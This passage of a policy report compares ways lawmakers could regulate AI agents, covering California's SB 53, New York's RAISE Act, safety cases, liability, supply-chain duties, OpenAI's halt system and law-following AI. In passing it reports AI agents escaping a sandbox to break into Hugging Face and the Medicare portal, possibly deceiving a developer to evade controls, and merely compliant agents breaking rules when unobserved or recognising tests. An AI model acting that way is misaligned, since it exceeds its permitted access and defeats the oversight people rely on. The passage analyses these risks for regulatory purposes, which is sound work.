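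The shortage affects some checks more than others. Evaluating a model from its weights requires rare specialists. Planting errors at 20 employers requires only modest software and some cooperative managers, and a labour inspectorate could learn to do it. Matching incidents to an old risk file mostly takes patience, if somebody required the company to deposit it.

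## What lawmakers can do when an assumption fails

If a regulator ran these checks on an AI office assistant and got poor results, lawmakers could extend the law's lists, as they did when they banned nudification apps. But they can only add harms that someone has identified. If nobody can identify the main harms in advance, lawmakers have to rely less on the failed assumption or allow only systems for which it holds.

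### Allow only settings narrow enough to assess

Faroldi proposes keeping product-style risk assessment for agents that work in tightly constrained settings. Lawmakers would require technical limits that keep an agent to its provider's stated purpose, rather than trusting the statement. A hiring agent, for example, might be able to read CVs and book interviews in one calendar but have no browser or email account.

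Faroldi wants European standards bodies to develop measurement methods for agents, separate from those based on intended purpose. These methods would test whole sequences of actions. For example, an agent might read an applicant's sick note in one step and lower her score in another, and a filter that checked each step separately could pass both.

But the technical limits can fail. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had started inside a sandbox. A firm could also test several narrow agents separately, then connect them into a broad one. The largest obstacle is probably commercial, because a general ban on open-ended agents would remove products that many people already use. Lawmakers are more likely to accept limits for high-stakes work, such as medical triage, than for every office assistant.

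### Regulate uses and the steps that lead to harm

Wang and colleagues argue that lawmakers should regulate how people use AI and the consequences of that use. This approach does not rely on the purpose assumption, because an employer that uses software to rank applicants has the same duties whatever the vendor says the software is for.

*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes SB 947, a bill California's legislature passed in 2026 that would forbid employers to discipline or dismiss workers solely on the output of an automated system. An employer that relied primarily on such a system would need a person to corroborate the output. The rule would cover both specialised personnel programs and general chatbots. But it again assumes that human oversight works, and a hurried manager could confirm the output every time without checking it.

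Wang and colleagues cite the example of genetically modified crops to show how rules about a technology can go wrong. EU legislation covered crops altered with recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the ones they replaced. Similarly, a developer could avoid a rule based on training compute by training an equally capable model with less compute.

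Another recommendation is to study the whole "risk chain", the sequence of steps that leads to a harm. For a biological weapon, someone needs an intention, an idea, a pathogen's genetic sequence, a live organism, and the means to grow, test and release it. A language model may help with the early steps, but the later ones require materials and a laboratory. Regulators can therefore screen orders for biological materials and license researchers who handle dangerous ones.

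At each step, regulators would ask what currently stops people, whether existing law depends on that barrier, and whether AI weakens it. For instance, controls on restricted ingredients would be much less effective if someone used a model to find a way to make a weapon from unrestricted ones.

Rules about uses may come too late for catastrophic harm, as Wang and colleagues accept. They would allow rules about the technology itself if three conditions hold:

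- Rules about uses are demonstrably impractical for the risk.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

AI agents create a further difficulty because the harm they cause may have little to do with what they are used for. One agent, for example, broke into the Medicare portal while researching medical spending.

### Regulate the developer

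Three American states place duties on the companies that develop the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed the veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law.

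California and New York drop the purpose assumption and use training compute and company revenue as triggers instead. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the text of California's statute, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes New York's triggers, which are the same.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
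| Models covered | Trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Same |
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, with affiliates | Same |
| Duties of all frontier developers | Publish a transparency report on each new model; report critical safety incidents | Same |
| Extra duties of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments; report to the state on risks from internal use | Same framework and summaries; register with the state |
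| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies New York's shorter reporting deadline as one of the main differences.

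California's SB 53 leaves most of the method for assessing risk to the company. A large developer chooses the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, publishes them, and must then keep to its own framework. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, presents this as a way for lawmakers to reduce both the risk of entrenching bad rules by acting too early and the risk that people get hurt while they wait for evidence. The law is meant to produce evidence for later laws while giving the state some power to check companies' claims.

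California's law also covers large developers' internal use of their own models, and it is unclear whether the EU Act does. A large developer's framework must address the risks of this use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, even for models it keeps off the market.

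Incident reporting is much narrower. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of several ways, such as helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. According to a California State Assembly analysis, most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm because legislators narrowed some categories.

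The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It would be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to produce it, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report. The law is based on the assumption that catastrophic risks are foreseeable, but it does not clearly require reports of near misses, which would help people foresee those risks.

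### Developers below the thresholds

These laws place few or no duties on small developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold must report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it does not need a safety framework. A company whose models are all below the threshold has no duties. California's legislators acknowledged in the statute's findings that such models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require additional legislation.

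That future may arrive quickly. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}$$

operations in two years. Even large developers can already fall below the line. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If California counts operations in the same way, Anthropic owes no transparency report under SB 53 on those models. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower and would catch more of them.

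There is a case for exempting small firms, because paperwork costs them proportionally more and few can afford the largest training runs. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but it cannot change them itself. A test based on what a model can do would fit the danger better than one based on compute or revenue, but a company would have to evaluate a model before it knew whether the law covered it.

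California's law lost its liability provisions before it passed (Winshell, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, 2025), and New York's law does not let individuals sue for violations (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). Enforcement therefore depends on the states. Governor Kathy Hochul did not announce the first full-time hire at New York's AI oversight office until September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire*, 2026), and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

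Congress could also override the states. A bipartisan discussion draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), but nobody has formally introduced it.

### Replace one approval with continuing duties

Food regulators rely less on a single approval. A cannery must identify where its process could go wrong, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, record every batch and act when a batch misses a limit. Inspectors check the plan and the records. Scholars call this management-based regulation because the law requires a company to manage its risks without prescribing exactly how.

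Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum recommend this approach for general-purpose AI in *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025). They argue that one set of detailed rules cannot fit systems with so many functions, and that regulators would struggle to check whether those systems meet performance standards. The approach gives up most of the assumption that risks can be assessed before release, since the company has to keep looking for them afterward. The EU's Code of Practice and the change control plans for medical devices already work partly this way.

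Lawmakers can organise such duties around a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. For an AI agent, the main claim might be that it cannot send personnel files outside the company. The evidence could include tests of the email filter, records of blocked attempts and counts of how many planted errors staff caught. If staff later miss more errors than the company assumed, it has to repair the argument or stop using the agent.

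A safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because its writers assumed the plane's long service record meant it was safe. Reed and colleagues see a similar danger in AI governance, where people may follow the procedures without controlling an agent because they know too little about it. They want reviewers to have live access to logs and, possibly, the authority to suspend a system. They think only automated supervision could keep up, so one AI system would have to check another.

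### What OpenAI's halt system can and cannot show

OpenAI has voluntarily adopted several of these measures, which it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. The company now requires safety cases and reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

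This is useful because it requires no forecast of what will go wrong. But a thousand agents that each take one action a second could still take 35,000 actions before they stop. The delay before anyone gives the order matters more:

$$T_{\text{total}} = T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{decide}} + 35 \text{ seconds}.$$

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach, so a faster switch would have made no difference. A halt system depends on monitoring and on someone willing to interrupt an expensive training run.

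An outsider can't tell from OpenAI's description whether the system can still halt jobs in 35 seconds under heavy load, whether it covers every job, or how often staff have hesitated to use it. An outsider also can't judge a safety case without seeing the evidence behind it. A regulator could test part of this with an unannounced drill, in which an inspector orders a halt and times it. New York's governor has said the state could require a "kill switch". Such a rule would be more useful if it included drills.

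### Make companies pay for harm

Lawmakers can also make companies liable for harm after it happens. Liability gives companies a reason to reduce risks that no regulator has thought of, so lawmakers don't need to list possible failures in advance. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing the EU's high-risk rules with liability for unlawful outcomes. For systems that companies keep updating, both the developer and the deployer would have to correct unlawful results quickly, and the developer could not pass that duty to its customers by contract.

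Kretschmer and colleagues divide responsibility by the source of the problem and by whether the system keeps changing. In one of their examples, a camera reads licence plates at a car park. The developer must update the system if the country changes its plate design, but the operator bears the loss if a driver uses a fake plate. The developer and deployer of a continuously updated chatbot would share liability when people manipulate it. Under this scheme, an employer would be responsible for hidden text that fools a fixed CV-ranking tool, but would share responsibility with the developer if the tool kept learning from new CVs.

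Foreseeability returns when a court has to decide whether a company was negligent. In a well-known American test from 1947, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of harm, $p$, multiplied by the loss, $L$. A company is careless if it omits a precaution for which

$$B < pL.$$

Suppose monitoring costs €50,000 a year and could prevent a data leak that would cost €10 million. If the company should have estimated the chance of a leak at 1 percent, the expected loss is €100,000, and the company was careless not to monitor. If nobody could reasonably have estimated the chance at more than 0.1 percent, the expected loss is only €10,000, and the victims may get nothing. Liability depends on the probability a reasonable company could have estimated beforehand, and for a new agent there may be no good estimate.

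Courts are also reluctant to blame the maker of a general tool for what others do with it. Wang and colleagues give the example of telephone makers, who are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. A developer whose model ends up in a hiring tool can make a similar argument, though the argument is weaker if the developer's own tests showed that the model ranked women too low.

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove negligence, but what could have been foreseen can still matter. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, applies strict liability to software. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Courts still consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, and a maker can usually escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed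 the defect. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not an unfair rejection for a job.

Reed and colleagues suggest judging an AI system's decision by whether it was at least as good as a human's would be in the same situation. An employer could then be responsible if its AI agent deletes 300 applications, because a competent clerk would not have done so, even if nobody foresaw that mistake. The standard works less well for tasks that no human could do at the same speed or scale.

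A more ordinary obstacle is that victims may lack the evidence to prove a claim. A rejected applicant who suspects a ranking tool was at fault needs data that only the employer and the vendor have. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped some victims obtain evidence and prove causation, but withdrew it in 2025. Reed and colleagues warn that liability can even discourage monitoring, because a company that records its system's failures creates evidence against itself. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring companies to keep logs and making it easier for a victim to win if they don't.

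### Spread duties along the supply chain

A bank that uses an AI agent may depend on a model developer, a cloud company and a software firm that adapted the model. Reed and colleagues argue that the bank can't manage risks that only its suppliers know about. Their proposals, from research that Microsoft funded, drop the assumption that a single provider can foresee the main failures, but still assume that the companies could foresee them if they shared what they know.

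Contracts are one way to share knowledge. British financial rules already require firms that outsource important work to ensure that the supplier discloses developments that could seriously affect its service, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to relevant data. Cloud companies responded by offering special terms to financial customers. A hiring law could require employers to buy only from vendors that disclose known failures. A small employer has little bargaining power, so the rule would work best if all its competitors had to demand the same terms.

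Lawmakers can also regulate the supplier directly. Britain's Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Designated companies must assess themselves every year, test how they would cope with disruption and take part in incident exercises. These duties address a danger that no single bank can see, which is that many banks' agents running on the same model may all sell the same asset at once without coordinating.

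Many important suppliers are foreign, and their governments may object to other countries regulating them. If every country regulates the same model developer through its own banks, hospitals and employers, the developer will face overlapping and sometimes contradictory duties. Even better contracts for sharing information cannot reveal every risk, because some failures arise only when one company's model interacts with another's software. Each company could disclose everything it knew and the customer would still have no warning.

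### Address rules to the agents themselves

The law could also impose duties directly on AI agents, as it does on people. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They would design agents to refuse illegal actions even when users ask for them, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. An agent told to reject every applicant over 50 would refuse because age discrimination is illegal, without needing a specific rule from its developer. O'Keefe and colleagues think this approach is now feasible because current models can read and interpret ordinary legal texts.

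Faroldi supports this approach for general agents and wants them to treat a law as a reason for action, not as a penalty to weigh against the expected gain. An agent that only weighs penalties might break a data protection rule whenever the likely fine was small. His proposal does not rely on the purpose or foreseeability assumptions, because a ban on theft applies even to methods of stealing that nobody has thought of.

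Faroldi holds that observation cannot reliably distinguish an AI agent that accepts a norm from one that merely complies with it. The two may behave identically until the merely compliant agent expects to break the norm without being caught. Tests provide weak evidence of the difference, since models often recognise them. The law tolerates the same uncertainty about people, partly because people fear punishment. An AI agent has no money to pay a fine, so someone else must pay it. For this reason, Faroldi recommends that the Commission study mandatory insurance and backup liability for developers.

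The law is also often unclear. It may be uncertain whether an agent can lawfully use an applicant's social media posts, and the answer can differ between countries. If the agent refers each unclear case to a person, the approach depends on human oversight again. If it decides alone, its developer has to trust its legal judgement in cases that no test covered. Law-following design is most convincing as an extra safeguard for clear prohibitions, such as those on theft and unauthorised access to computers.

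### Comparing cost, speed and remaining assumptions

| Response | Main cost | Speed | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow settings | Lost generality | Fast for one product, slow where standards are missing | The technical limits hold |
| Rules about uses | Enforcement against many users | Fast where laws already exist | Someone notices the use, and any required human check works |
| Duties on developers | Low for most firms | Already in force in California | Thresholds catch the dangerous models, and developers report honestly |
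| Continuing duties | Permanent staff and monitoring | Months to set up, then continuous | The company looks for bad news and acts on it |
| Liability | Lawsuits and insurance | Years for each case | Victims can prove their case, often including foreseeability |
| Supply-chain duties | Contracts and overlapping rules | Moderate within one sector, slow across borders | Shared information is enough to reveal the risk |
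| Law-following agents | Research and more refusals | Partly available, unproven for general agents | Good behaviour in tests continues in use |

Transparency duties are light enough to adopt now, but they do little for someone treated unfairly by a hiring tool. A rule about employment decisions and a right to evidence would help that person more, and lawmakers can adopt both before testing of general models improves. A spending cap or a halt system is more useful when an AI agent behaves unexpectedly, because it can limit the damage before anyone understands the cause.

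The responses also work better together. The logs required by a continuing duty can help a victim prove a claim, and the prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to take its safety case seriously. But combining responses adds cost, and several can fail for the same reason. If nobody notices that an agent has caused harm, the company won't halt it, the state won't receive an incident report, and the victim won't sue.
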